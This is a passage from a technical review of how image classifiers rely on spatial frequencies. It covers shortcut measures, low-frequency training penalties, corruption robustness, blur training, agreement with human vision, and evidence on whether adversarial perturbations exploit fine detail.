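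On CIFAR-10, filtering half of the training images with DFM-X left a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images at 92.1%, and its average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 77.5% to 81.4%. AugMix reached 83.5% on corrupted images, and the two methods together reached 84.6%. DFM-X also helped a little against attacks. At a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 60.7% under FGSM and from 38.4% to 45.9% under PGD. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use a wider range of frequencies.

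The results don't establish that explanation, because they measure accuracy and don't show whether the shortcuts became weaker. Training with random masks might have had the same effect, since it would also force a network to cope with missing frequencies. The maps also appear to come from test images, which would let a little information about the test set into training. DFM-X's gain under attack and the 2025 finding that shortcut classes resist FGSM better can both be true, because the first comes from comparing two networks and the second from comparing classes within a network.

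He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, did measure shortcuts after training. Their method changes the training images in two ways, both based on what the network has learned so far. One alters the strengths of low frequencies to raise the loss. The other deletes frequencies at random, most often those to which the loss is most sensitive. They then tested a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10 images filtered with dominant frequency maps and averaged the results over the ten classes.

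| Training method | Average true positives | Average false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| AugMix | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| Stylised images | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Altering low frequencies only | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| Deleting sensitive frequencies only | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| Both parts together | 21.2% | 3.0% |

Only the combination lowered both figures. Each part used alone raised false positives, perhaps because the network replaced one shortcut with another. For instance, when the method disturbs only the low frequencies, a network can rely on the high ones instead. The combination also raised accuracy from 46.1% to 67.9% in a test where a network learns from pictures in one style and has to classify pictures in others, such as sketches and cartoons. Several methods that don't target shortcuts came close or did better, with one reaching 70.4%, so the improvement may have little to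 do with shortcuts.

Results for individual classes can also differ from the average. AugMix lowered the average true positive rate from 28.6% to 24.2% but raised the rate for container ships from 54% to 88%. A method could therefore look successful while making one shortcut much stronger. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how robust the measure is. Until someone does, a fall of a few points could reflect either weaker shortcuts or a change in how the network responds to images with 95% of their frequencies missing.

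## What is gained and lost when a classifier is made to use low frequencies?

Researchers have reduced networks' reliance on high frequencies by filtering the input, changing the training images or penalising sensitivity to fine detail. These methods tend to improve accuracy on noisy or blurred photographs, and blurring can make a network's mistakes more like people's. However, the methods usually reduce accuracy on clear photographs, and several also reduce it in fog or at low contrast.

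### Filters, altered images and penalties

The simplest way to make a classifier use low frequencies is to put a low-pass filter in front of it. This lowered the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' networks on clean images by about 4 to 5 percentage points, even though the networks had been trained with the filter. A milder method is to blur only some of the training images. The network can still learn fine detail from the sharp images, but it must also learn to classify images without it.

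Training on noisy images is a less direct way to make a classifier use low frequencies. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel by a separate random amount, which adds the same average power at every frequency, while a photograph's power falls as frequency rises. If the photograph's power falls with the square of frequency and equals the noise's power at 6 cycles per image, it is 36 times the noise's power at 1 cycle and a quarter of it at 12 cycles. The noise makes fine detail an unreliable guide to the label, so training tends to make the network depend on coarser patterns.

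Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, penalised the sensitivity itself. They computed how the loss changes with each pixel, as FGSM does, and applied the Fourier transform to the result. This gives *F*(*u*,*v*), the sensitivity of the loss to a small change in each wave. The share of the total at a distance *k* from the centre of the spectrum is

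$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{(u,v)\,\text{at distance}\,k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{(u,v)\neq \text{centre}}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

and the network learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

where *L*<sub>CE</sub> is the usual loss, *N* is the width of the image in pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies above about 5 cycles per image on CIFAR-10 and above about 37 on a 224-pixel photograph.

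The group trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested them on low-pass images. The table gives their accuracy.

| Training | Whole images | *r* = 11 | *r* = 7 | *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Adversarial training | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |

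At *r* = 5, only 81 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel remain. The network trained with the penalty still classified 78.3% of these images correctly, compared with 18.6% for the ordinary network. This test favours the penalty, because the filter removes almost exactly the frequencies that the penalty covers. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unfiltered images by nearly 8 percentage points.

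The noise-trained network did hardly better than the ordinary one at *r* = 5. Training a network to tolerate noise in fine detail evidently does little to help it classify images that lack that detail.

The penalty reduced accuracy much less on larger photographs. On 25 ImageNet classes, accuracy on whole images was 84.4% with the penalty and 84.6% without it, and at *r* = 37 it was 83.0% with the penalty and 77.2% without it. The smaller loss makes sense, since 37 cycles per image show an object in much finer detail than 5 do. Another version of the penalty, which encouraged equal sensitivity to all frequency bands, raised accuracy on whole images to 88.5%. For these photographs, using a wide range of frequencies seems to work better than avoiding the high ones.

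The penalty limits only the *share* of a network's sensitivity that is at high frequencies, so a network can satisfy it by becoming more sensitive to low frequencies without becoming less sensitive to high ones.

*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes a related penalty on differences between a network's responses to an image and to a low-pass copy of it. With this penalty, a ResNet-18's accuracy on damaged images rose by only 0.3 points, mainly because it did better on blur, while its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 84.8% to 84.2%.

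### Adding one wave at a time

A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies disrupt a network. To make one, Yin and colleagues added a single wave to the test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for each frequency (*i*,*j*):

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+s\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here *U*<sub>i,j</sub> is a pattern of stripes whose squared pixel values add up to 1, *v* sets its strength, and *s* is randomly +1 or −1. They then plotted each error rate at the pattern's position in the spectrum, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

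For CIFAR-10 the researchers set *v* to 4, which changes a typical pixel value by about an eighth of its range, so the stripes are easy to see. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. The difference was clearer when the researchers added random noise at only the very lowest frequencies, where the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the networks trained with noise or adversarial perturbations.

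Heat maps can mislead because every added wave has the same strength, whatever its frequency. High-frequency waves are much weaker in photographs, so an added one is less like anything in the network's training data. Heat maps also measure disruption rather than reliance, since strong stripes can change a network's predictions even at a frequency it never used to recognise anything.

*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) still uses the method, on networks with 90% of their weights removed. It adds a numerical score for the accuracy lost, averaged separately for low frequencies (|*i*| + |*j*| ≤ 8) and high ones.

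### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues tested how these sensitivities affect more natural kinds of damage using CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. One kind, shot noise, resembles the grain of a photograph taken in dim light. Another, contrast, fades a picture towards a uniform grey. The table gives the accuracy of four networks, averaged over the five strengths.

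| Test images | Ordinary | Trained with noise | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

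All three methods improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on foggy and low-contrast ones. Noise training had the largest effects, adding 25 points on shot noise and losing 25 on reduced contrast. The group's explanation is that noise and blur mostly change high frequencies while fog and fading mostly change low ones, so a network that depends on low frequencies does better with noise and blur but worse with fog and fading.

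Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how one averages the results. Adversarial training raised average accuracy by nearly 4 points. But researchers often divide a network's error rate on each corruption by an ordinary network's and then average the ratios. By that measure, adversarial training increased errors by 8%, because it nearly tripled the error rate in fog, which had been low to begin with.

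A network can gain one kind of robustness without losing the other. A network trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of distortions to the training images, was 86.1% accurate on the corrupted images overall, 94.6% on those with fog and 95.3% on those with reduced contrast. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images than a network trained in the ordinary way. The researchers had removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast distortions beforehand, so these results did not come simply from training on the corruptions used in the test.

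### Why fog is hard to explain by frequency

Frequency does not completely explain these results, because training on low-frequency noise can make a network worse at recognising objects in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest.

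They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content. The random noise also lacks fog's smooth, connected patches, which form because fog's waves line up. Average strengths don't capture this difference.

The frequency account also explains the contrast corruption poorly. Reducing contrast weakens fine detail and coarse shading by the same proportion. It counts as a low-frequency corruption only because most of a photograph's power is at low frequencies. Noise training may instead do badly here because it teaches a network to disregard faint patterns, and reducing contrast makes every pattern faint. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the network with the low-pass filter also lost 13 points on low-contrast images and had never trained on noise.

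A more recent result supports the idea that noise training itself does damage. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small vision transformer with the DINOv2 method on 100 ImageNet classes, adding noise to only one random square of each training image. The noisy squares raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%. Accuracy in fog and at reduced contrast also rose by about 2 points each, perhaps because the network could still learn to use faint patterns in the clean part of each image. Accuracy on Gaussian blur fell by about 2 points.

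Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that a network can be made more sensitive to low frequencies without losing accuracy in fog. On their 25 ImageNet classes, a strong training penalty that favored low frequencies raised accuracy from 59.2% to 71.5% on out-of-focus images, from 44.6% to 46.7% in fog, and from 40.9% to 46.6% at reduced contrast. Adversarial training also concentrates sensitivity at low frequencies, but it gave only 13.7% accuracy in fog and 18.5% at reduced contrast. A penalty that favored equal sensitivity across frequencies gave the highest accuracy in fog (59.7%) and at reduced contrast (53.0%), though doubling its strength lowered accuracy in fog to 40.5%, below that of the ordinary network.

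The number of frequencies a network depends on may matter more than whether they are low. The texture classifiers of Şirin and colleagues depended on a handful of the lowest frequencies, and they failed badly in fog but lost little accuracy under mild blur. With the low-frequency penalty on ImageNet, a network could still use every frequency up to about 37 cycles per image, so it had other information to use when fog covered the coarsest shading.

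### Small objects and similar classes

Blur hurts performance more when the task requires detail. In the COCO detection experiment described earlier, low-pass filtering at *r* = 128 lowered mean average precision by about 8 points. Even at this high cutoff, an object a twentieth as wide as the picture keeps only about 6 cycles across its width, roughly what a CIFAR-10 picture keeps at *r* = 6. The detector was not trained on filtered images, so retraining might recover some of the loss.

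Telling similar classes apart also seems to need fine detail. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) describes tests of a ResNet-18 on fine-grained classification with 518-pixel images, using low-pass and matching high-pass filters at seven strengths each. Accuracy declined much more gradually with high-pass filtering than with low-pass filtering. The paper's explanation is that weak low-pass filtering removes only noise, while stronger filtering degrades the edges and markings that distinguish the classes.

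### Training on blurred images

Training on blurred images gives a network practice at classifying without fine detail, and the benefits extend beyond blurred images. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks on greyscale ImageNet photographs, with equal numbers of sharp images and images at four levels of blur. They then showed the networks striped patterns to find which frequencies each unit responded to most. These frequencies were much lower in the blur-trained networks than in ordinary ones.

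Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of image damage, including several kinds of random noise that the networks had not been trained on. This strong form of blur training did not help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast, which matches the earlier CIFAR-10 results. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, the networks classified it by shape more than 60% of the time.

The order in which a network sees blurred and sharp images during training affects how well it tolerates blur. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, compared mixing blurred and sharp images throughout training with starting on blurred images and gradually sharpening them. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, became about as tolerant of blur as people are when trained on the mixture. When the images were gradually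 sharpened, it became little more tolerant than it did with ordinary training, presumably because it stopped using coarse patterns once it could use fine ones.

Training a network on low frequencies first may increase its reliance on high ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested a schedule that used images shrunk to 112 pixels for the first three quarters of training and full-sized images after that. Compared with ordinary training, this schedule raised accuracy at reduced contrast from 51.5% to 55.2% and lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.1% to 29.6%. The group took this as a sign of a bias towards high frequencies, but the evidence is indirect and the differences are only a few points.

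A gradual schedule can work if it limits more than sharpness. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) changed the training images over time to imitate how sight develops from birth to the age of 25. Early images were blurred, had little colour and lacked all waves below a certain strength, and each restriction eased during training. They measured shape bias using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A balanced version of the schedule raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.83 on a large dataset of everyday objects, but lowered its accuracy by about 4 points. Another version reached a shape bias of 0.70 and was 2 points more accurate than ordinary training.

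A smaller experiment tested each restriction separately. Gradual blur alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, while removing weak waves raised it to 0.73. The researchers concluded that sensitivity to contrast matters more than sharpness. But the two are hard to separate, because fine waves are usually weak, so removing weak waves also removes most of the high frequencies. It keeps strong fine detail, such as sharp outlines, which blur would destroy. The full schedule also helped in simulated snow and rain, unlike Jang and Tong's blur.

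In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 partly by having it imitate a network trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so mainly captures edges. They compared several training methods by adding noise near the top of the frequency range to ImageNet photographs.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Points lost to high-frequency noise |
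|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 29.6 |
| Imitating the event-camera network | 69.7% | 12.2 |
| Imitating a network trained on edge drawings | 71.1% | 35.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 16.2 |
| Stylised images | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 1.5 |

The result for Gaussian noise shows that a network can become less sensitive to high-frequency noise without losing accuracy on clean images. Better shape recognition doesn't necessarily reduce sensitivity to this noise. The network that imitated one trained on edge drawings was about 4 points better than the ordinary network at recognising sketches, but it lost more accuracy under the noise. The event-camera method had the usual weakness at reduced contrast. Its advantage over the ordinary network under high-frequency noise shrank from 17.4 points to 4.2 when both used a stronger training recipe.

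### Agreement with people

Wolff and colleagues blurred OpenCLIP's test images, in the experiment described earlier, to follow up a puzzling result about Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier. Imagen's mistakes resembled people's more closely than those of any earlier model. Some researchers credited this to its having learned to generate images, but Wolff and colleagues suspected the real cause was that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 pixels, which removes high frequencies. They could test this idea on OpenCLIP because it doesn't generate images.

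| Classifier | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| People, compared with each other | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

Shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's and closed most of the gap between them in shape bias, so image generation isn't needed to explain Imagen's result. Blurring the images closed more than half of the original gap in error consistency between OpenCLIP and people, but lowered accuracy by 6 points. A filter fitted to the human responses did slightly better, with an error consistency of 0.38, but the researchers tested it on the same images they used to fit it.

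Part of the improvement may come simply from matching people's accuracy, as noted earlier. The formula for error consistency gives a rough idea of how much:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of images on which the model and a person are both right or both wrong, and *p*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If a model is right on 78% of images and a person on 72%, they must disagree on at least 6%, which limits κ to 0.84. When blur lowers the model's accuracy to 72%, the limit rises to 1. Raising OpenCLIP's 0.28 in the same proportion would give about 0.33, so matching the accuracies might account for roughly half of the rise to 0.37. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmark averages κ over many separate tests. A firmer check would be to lower the model's accuracy by the same amount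 without removing high frequencies.

The rest of the rise suggests that ordinary models disagree with people partly because they receive detail that the people in these experiments could not use. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then a pattern of noise, while the model received the image at full sharpness. When Wolff and colleagues replaced the blur with a filter based on measurements of human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds, error consistency was almost as high, at 0.365.

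The blur that best makes networks match people would probably be weaker if the people had longer to look. Participants in the noise-masking study by Subramanian and colleagues had unlimited time and relied most on frequencies of about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Wolff's blur cuts waves at 28 cycles to about a quarter of their strength and almost eliminates those at 56. People also use fine detail better than networks do in some tests. When Yoshihara and colleagues showed both groups images with only a band of fairly high frequencies, people recognised more of the objects, and training networks on blurred images did little to narrow the gap.

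## What is the case that adversarial perturbations exploit high-frequency reliance?

If a network's predictions depend on detail that people don't notice, an attacker can change a prediction by changing that detail, without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues made this argument in 2019. It is appealing because it would explain both why tiny changes affect networks so much and why people don't see them.

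High frequencies are faint, which makes the argument stronger. A typical 12-cycle wave is a twelfth as strong as a typical one-cycle wave, so a linear network has to give it 12 times the weight for both to affect the score equally. The same weight multiplies anything an attacker adds, so a perturbation of fixed strength moves the score 12 times as far at 12 cycles as at one.

The strong version of the claim is that reliance on high frequencies is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. If so, a network without this reliance should resist most attacks, and attacks that use only low frequencies should mostly fail. The weak version is that this reliance is one of several weaknesses an attacker can exploit, so removing it would leave the others. Much of the evidence fits both versions.

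### A proof and its condition

Wang and colleagues stated part of the argument formally, as Corollary 1. It uses the assumption discussed earlier (A1), that people perceive only the low-frequency component *x*<sub>l</sub> and so give it the same label as the whole image *x*. A second assumption (A2) is that there is at least one image for which the network gives *x* and *x*<sub>l</sub> different labels. The corollary states that the network cannot classify this image both accurately and robustly if

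$$\epsilon > d(x,x_l)$$

which means that the perturbation budget must exceed the distance between the image and its low-pass version.

The proof has two cases. If the network labels *x* incorrectly, it is not accurate on that image. If it labels *x* correctly, then by A2 it labels *x*<sub>l</sub> incorrectly. Since *x*<sub>l</sub> lies within the budget, an attacker can submit it in place of *x*, so the network is not robust on that image.

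The attack in this proof is a blur that removes the whole high-frequency component. To see whether it fits a realistic budget, take a row of 32 pixels, half with brightness 0.2 and half with 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. The row repeats at its ends, as the Fourier transform assumes. If *n* = 0 is the first bright pixel, the row is a sum of eight waves around the average brightness:

$$x(n)=0.5+\frac{0.3}{8}\sum_{k=1,3,\dots,15}\frac{\sin\big(\pi k(2n+1)/32\big)}{\sin\big(\pi k/32\big)}$$

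At *n* = 0, every fraction in the sum equals 1, so each wave contributes 0.0375. Removing frequencies above 12 deletes the waves of 13 and 15 cycles. The bright pixel falls from 0.8 to 0.725, and its dark neighbour rises from 0.2 to 0.275. The change of 0.075 is about 19/255, more than twice the usual budget of 8/255.

The corollary therefore does not cover standard attacks on such an image. A higher cutoff would not help, because deleting the 15-cycle wave alone changes these pixels by nearly 10/255. With the cutoff at 12, the blur changes them by an eighth of the difference in brightness across the edge. It stays within a budget of 8/255 only if that difference is less than about a quarter of the full range, and many outlines in photographs have more contrast than that.

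Softer images may also fail the condition. In a 32×32-pixel photograph that followed the inverse-square law, with a pixel standard deviation of 0.2, removing the frequencies beyond *r* = 12 would change a typical pixel by about 0.07.

Even when the budget is large enough, the corollary guarantees only one vulnerable image. Blurring is also a much weaker attack than PGD. Jo and Bengio's ordinary network misclassified 23% of low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images at *r* = 11, whereas Wang's ResNet-18 misclassified 99.7% of images under PGD. Most of PGD's effect must therefore come from something other than deleting fine detail.

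The informal argument does not need the condition on the budget, because an attacker can alter the high-frequency component slightly instead of removing it. But the corollary does not cover how a network responds to slight alterations, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Smooth kernels

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in the first layer's kernels, which act directly on the image. A smooth kernel, in which neighbouring weights are similar, weakens fine detail, so later layers receive less of it. In pictures of the kernels, those of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 looked smoother than those of a standard one.

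They then smoothed the kernels of both networks without any further training. To each weight they added a multiple of its eight neighbours, copying the border weights outwards where a neighbour was missing:

$$w_{i,j}\leftarrow w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal{N}(i,j)}w_{h,k}$$

The table gives some of the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.03 is roughly 8/255.

| Network | Smoothing (ρ) | Clean images | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
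|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Standard | 0.25 | 74.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Standard | 1.0 | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | None | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 1.0 | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

At a budget of 0.03, the strongest smoothing raised the standard network's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 8.6% but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 22.5 points. Adversarial training reached 40.3%, about five times the gain, and lowered clean accuracy by 14.9 points. Blocking fine detail seems to have made a few attacks fail, which gives some support to the weak version of the claim. However, the much smaller gain from smoothing suggests that smooth kernels are not the main reason adversarial training works. The comparison is a little unfair to smoothing, because the later layers could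 not adapt to the new kernels.

The 8.6% may be too high. A larger budget gives an attacker more options, so accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows. Tripling the budget lowered the smoothed standard network's accuracy only to 7.8%, which may mean that PGD failed on some images where a better attack would succeed. The smoothing formula could cause this because it adds weights without dividing by their number. With ρ = 1, a kernel responds nine times as strongly to a flat patch of colour, and very large signals can make a network so confident that the gradient PGD follows almost vanishes.

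Wang and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels, but that smooth kernels do not always make a network robust. Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues later constrained the frequencies in the kernels during ordinary training, and found that the networks' decisions shifted towards low-frequency information such as shapes (*Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, 2023).

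Other comparisons of kernels only partly agree. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured the kernels' total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but raised it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. Yet robust accuracy rose most in ResNet-50, from 0.4% to 36.1%. These averages cover all convolutional layers, but the first-layer kernels of the robust ResNet-50 did look smoother. The first layer of the robust AlexNet also blocked random noise that the standard AlexNet's first layer let through.

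Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, studied 71 robust networks. In nearly all of those with three-by-three-pixel kernels in the first layer, many of these kernels added up the colour channels as a one-pixel kernel would. A one-pixel kernel passes every spatial frequency equally, so it does not blur the image. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these kernels, combined with the network's next step, which sets negative values to zero, remove small changes. Their pictures of the first layer's output show perturbations disappearing from parts of the image. If they are right, the first layer of a robust network may remove perturbations because they are small, whatever their frequency.

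Robust and standard networks also differed greatly in the deepest layers, but in the opposite direction. Many of the standard networks' kernels there looked like blurring filters, while the robust networks' kernels had more structure. These layers do not act on the image directly, so we can infer little from their kernels' smoothness about which image frequencies a network uses.

*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) supports the original observation with a Fourier transform of the first-layer kernels of a ResNet-20. The adversarially trained network's kernels had more power at low frequencies and less at high ones. But the paper flattens each kernel into a list of 27 numbers, joining its rows and colour channels end to end, so the transform's frequencies only roughly correspond to spatial frequencies in an image.

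### The spectrum of a perturbation

Yin and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2019 by examining the perturbations themselves. They ran PGD on test images, subtracted each original from its attacked version and took the Fourier transform of the difference. They then averaged the size of each coefficient over the successful attacks. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs. For a standard network, they described the perturbations as "uniformly distributed across frequency components", but also as higher in frequency than natural images.

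Both descriptions can be true, because natural images have most of their power at low frequencies. In a 32×32-pixel image, a perturbation with a flat spectrum has 57% of its power beyond *r* = 12, compared with about an eighth for a typical photograph. Random noise also has a flat spectrum and would count as high-frequency by this measure, so a flat spectrum does not show that the attack targeted high frequencies.

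A perturbation's spectrum also depends on the attack. FGSM and PGD usually follow the sign of the gradient, and taking the sign of a smooth pattern creates sharp jumps, which contain high frequencies. Yin and colleagues warned that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are therefore not well defined, and titled their section on the subject "Adversarial examples are not strictly a high frequency phenomenon". They expected an attacker who searched only low frequencies to find errors easily. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) similarly describes attacks on standard networks as using both high and low frequencies, and attacks on robust networks as using mainly low ones.

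Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, examined whether more robust networks generally rely more on low frequencies. They began with two networks trained on brain recordings as well as labelled images. One was a ResNet-18 trained to treat two images as similar when neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex responded to them similarly. The other was a VGG19 trained to predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex.

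For each image, the group looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network choose a given wrong class. They summarised the perturbation's spectrum by its half-power frequency, below which half of its power lies. The table gives this frequency as a fraction of the image's width in pixels, so 0.5 is the limit along the horizontal and vertical axes. A flat spectrum would have a half-power frequency of 0.40.

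| Network | Average smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 0.442 |
| ResNet-18 with mouse data | 3.09/255 | 0.316 |
| VGG19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 0.316 |
| VGG19 with monkey data | 2.64/255 | 0.306 |

The ResNet-18 results fit the claim well because, with the mouse data, an attacker needed a perturbation more than twice as large, and its power moved to lower frequencies. The VGG19 results fit less well because even the ordinary network's perturbations were lower in frequency than random noise, and the monkey data made the network more than a third harder to fool but hardly changed the spectrum. Li and colleagues suggest that the monkey's visual cortex also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency.

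They also tested reliance without an attack, by combining the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of an image from another class. As the cutoff between the two parts rises, a network becomes more likely to choose the class of the low-frequency part. The ordinary ResNet-18 switched to that class at about 8 cycles per image and the one with mouse data at about 6, so the more robust network needed a smaller range of low frequencies to recognise the image. This is better evidence of reliance than a perturbation's spectrum, because both parts of the test image contain natural information about a class.

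The group then compared 17 networks for colour CIFAR-10 images, including seven trained for adversarial robustness. All seven had lower half-power frequencies than the ordinary networks, and networks with lower half-power frequencies generally needed larger perturbations to fool them. Nine ImageNet networks showed the same correlation for adversarial attacks. But a simple division into low and high frequencies explained robustness to ordinary image damage less accurately on these larger images.

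*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* describes similar evidence from inside networks. Its tests used small striped patches to find the spatial frequency that each artificial neuron responded to most. These frequencies were closer to those found in a macaque's primary visual cortex when the network was robust than when it was not.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

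In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested which frequencies of a perturbation cause the most harm to accuracy. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and then applied low-pass filters of different strengths. When only the lowest frequencies remained, convolutional networks classified the attacked images about as accurately as equally blurred clean ones. As the filter let through more frequencies, accuracy on clean images kept rising, but accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. They also swapped frequencies between clean and attacked images, and found that the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation did most of the harm to a standard ResNet-18.

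This is good evidence that ordinary attacks on convolutional networks work largely through middle and high frequencies. It doesn't show that other attacks would fail, because the attacker did not look for a perturbation that survives the filter. The result also did not extend to vision transformers. PGD again reduced their accuracy to zero, but low and middle frequencies caused much of the drop. It is hard to argue that high-frequency reliance is the main cause of vulnerability in general, because networks that are just as vulnerable fail through other frequencies.

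The strongest recent support comes from *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested CLIP on 1,000 ImageNet images. Removing middle and high frequencies abruptly changed CLIP's internal description of an attacked image, even at an attack budget of 1/255. Its descriptions of clean images and images with random noise changed much more gradually. The paper also tested attacks confined to one frequency band at a time. Low-frequency attacks needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255, and left visible wavy patterns in the image.

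This eightfold difference is consistent with the idea that networks amplify faint detail, but some of it may arise because there are more high-frequency waves for an attack to use. Frequencies up to 30 cycles make up only about 6% of the coefficients in a 224-pixel image. If a network were equally sensitive to every wave, the effect of an attack of fixed total strength would grow with the square root of the number of waves it could use. An attack limited to the low band would then have to be roughly four times as strong as one that used all the other frequencies to have the same effect.

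Nie's results also don't show that models are safe from low-frequency attacks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports attacks on a model that answers questions about images, with a budget of 8/255. Low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted attacks all succeeded at high rates, and the high-frequency attacks succeeded on 82% of 400 images. The two studies may be compatible, because a budget large enough for every kind of attack to succeed hides differences in their efficiency. The CLIP study found the clearest advantage for high frequencies at budgets below 4/255.

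In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 5,002 clean images, among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, that a standard ResNet-50 classified correctly and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 got wrong. When they removed all frequencies above *r* = 30 from those images, the standard network's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 23.7%. This suggests that much of the accuracy a network loses through adversarial training comes from fine detail, as we would expect if adversarial perturbations exploit reliance on high frequencies.

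The way the images were selected may explain part of the fall in accuracy. An image that only one of two similar networks classifies correctly is probably difficult, so almost any change to it could cause an error. Zooming in on these images also lowered the standard network's accuracy. On images that both networks had classified correctly, accuracy was still 85.1% after filtering, but this was with a milder filter (*r* = 50).

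The same study found 2,140 images that only the robust network classified correctly. Removing frequencies above *r* = 50 corrected the standard network's answer on 31.8% of them, so fine detail had apparently misled it. The researchers then moved this detail onto other images that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the new image the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, close to chance for 1,000 classes. The detail evidently had its effect only in combination with the rest of the original image, so a network can depend on fine detail that does not signal a class independently of the image it came from.

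### What a correlation cannot show

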